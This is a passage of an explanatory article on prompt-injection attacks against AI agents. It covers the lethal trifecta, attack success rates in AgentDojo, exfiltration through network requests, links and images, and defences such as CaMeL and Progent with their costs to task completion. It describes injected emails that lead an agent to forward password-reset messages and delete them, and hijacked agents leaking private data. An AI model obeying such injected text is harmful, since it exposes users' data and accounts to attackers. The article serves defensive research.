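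In the third version, the model can search private mail and send messages without asking the user. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The attacker could use those messages to take over the user's other accounts.

The model and the attacker's effort are the same in all three versions, but the damage ranges from a wrong label to stolen accounts. This difference matters even if attacks rarely succeed. At the 0.21% attack success rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 hostile emails would hijack the assistant about twice. That would be a nuisance if the assistant can only label emails, but it could do serious harm if the attacker can use the assistant to steal password-reset messages.

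### The same model in different settings

The setting a model works in also affects how often attacks succeed. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents in AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat program Slack. They paired five ordinary tasks with four hostile goals in each setting. Plain injected instructions hijacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in banking, but almost never in the workspace and travel tasks.

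The low rates don't mean those two settings are safe. When Hofer and colleagues used TAP to find better wording, the average success rate across all four settings rose to about 45%. The order of the settings can also change with the model and the attack. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), AgentDojo's standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked 87% of the time in Slack, 51% in travel and 24% in banking. Slack had the highest rate for all five models tested.

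The settings differ in their tools, the users' requests and the attackers' goals, so these results don't show what makes Slack riskier. Ma and colleagues did find that vague requests are easier to exploit. The standard attack worked on GPT-4o mini 43% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 88% of the time when the user left the action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Only 24 cases were of the second kind, but the result makes sense because the user is telling the agent to take instructions from text that an attacker may be able to edit.

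### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs all three. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, the private data is what the attacker steals, and the way out gets that data to the attacker. The third version of the email assistant has all three, because a mailbox contains private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail.

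Removing one element prevents this kind of theft but not other kinds of harm. An assistant that can email only the user's colleagues can't send secrets to an outsider, but it could still delete an important message or ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

Users usually want an agent to read both private data and outside material, so its ability to send data out is often the easiest thing to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. The mode also disables some functions, and OpenAI's head of security recommends it only for people at higher risk.

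In *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a hostile web page got an agent using a small open model to send out private data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the agent sent the data in a network request and its answer looked normal. Restricting where the agent could send data worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

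However, it is difficult to find every way data can leave a system. In several cases collected in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a rule allowed more than its designers had intended. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, but these included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could have an account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails without approval only to its own user, but images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them. Claude's web-browsing tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, so a researcher built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

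Asking the user to approve each action is another common limit, but people approve too many of them. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers of its coding tool, Claude Code, each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The tool's auto mode, which decides which actions to allow without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. The test also doesn't show how much of the protection came from the models' training and how much from auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

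### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing through outside data |
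| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside data but has no tools | Corrupt the second model's output |
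| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends outside text to a model without tools | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Hide instructions in the data that the model still reads |

The email assistant that only returns labels resembles the map step of map-reduce. An assistant asked to "send today's schedule to my boss" could instead fix its plan before reading the calendar, limiting itself to reading the schedule and sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar invitation could then change the text of the email but not add another recipient.

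These designs make the system more specialised but leave the model general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of generality because they think agents built for arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is a detailed version of the code-then-execute design. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to do the job. A second model processes untrusted text but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as one against emailing private data to someone not authorised to read it. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

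Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against attacks that a language model rewrote for up to six rounds, using only information about which earlier versions had worked. They also tested Progent, which limits the agent's tool use to what the user's request seems to need. These are the results for AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: no defence | Attacks succeeded: Progent | Attacks succeeded: CaMeL |
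|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and rewording the attacks made almost no difference because CaMeL doesn't rely on detecting them. The injection detector PIGuard caught all the standard attacks on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the reworded ones succeeded.

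However, CaMeL also lowered the agents' task completion rates by 25 to 51 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted most attacks, it lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 points and the task completion rate by 30. That trade-off might be reasonable for an agent that can make large payments, but not for one that sorts newsletters.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

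They also found a weakness in systems where several agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the summary contained a hostile instruction from the database. The third agent received that instruction as part of its own request, so it also emailed the information to an outsider.

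On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Passing the data separately from the request stopped all the remaining attacks, but it lowered average task completion on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

CaMeL's use outside research seems limited. The security company Sophos says that no production-grade implementation exists.

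### Jobs that need broad access

The main objection to such limits is that they make general-purpose agents much less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failed tasks failed because the agent had to plan before it had seen any data. Someone repairing a program reads the error message and then decides what to try next, but an agent using CaMeL has to include every possible next step in its original program. It also can't plan how to carry out an online to-do list before it has read the list.

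The table above may understate how much limiting the system reduces task completion in open-ended work. Ma and colleagues also tested Progent on AgentDyn, a collection of less predictable tasks in software development, shopping and everyday life. With Progent, GPT-4o mini completed 6.7% of these tasks, down from 46.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.7%, down from 36.7%. On the AgentDojo tasks, Progent lowered their completion rates by only about 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

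If a job needs very broad access, restrictions may provide little security. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attacks, and Progent cut performance on ordinary tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with usable measurements. Meta-SecAlign, which changes the model's training, did reduce attacks.

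In this case, changing the model worked better than limiting the system, although Meta-SecAlign keeps the model general instead of narrowing it. This is probably because an agent can do almost anything through a command line, so the access it needs for its job is also enough for the attack. Nguyen and colleagues apply their conclusion only to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, not to the full versions.

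### Wrong answers within the permitted task

Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't make its answers correct. The email assistant that only returns labels could still label a fraudulent bill as an invoice. If other software automatically pays everything with that label, the attacker gets the money even though the model never had access to a bank account. A developer therefore has to consider what people and programs do with the model's output, as well as which tools the model can use.

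Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that contain false data instead of instructions. For example, part of a hostile email may look to the model like a separate message from a trusted colleague. The agent then does what the user asked but relies on the attacker's information. Choi and colleagues ran 108 of these attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2:

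| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Plan, then execute | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions worked on the same agent only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. The agent's training to resist injected instructions evidently gave little protection against false data. Keeping the plan fixed helped only slightly, because the attacker didn't need to change it.

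CaMeL's ordinary policies failed partly because a programming error made the system lose track of where some values came from. Its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

None of these studies compared a restricted general-purpose model with a specialised model on the same job. If an assistant only returns labels, the worst either model can do is return a wrong one, so the better choice is whichever makes fewer mistakes on hostile emails. If an assistant reads private mail and sends messages, requiring approval before it sends anything may protect the user more than narrowing the model.
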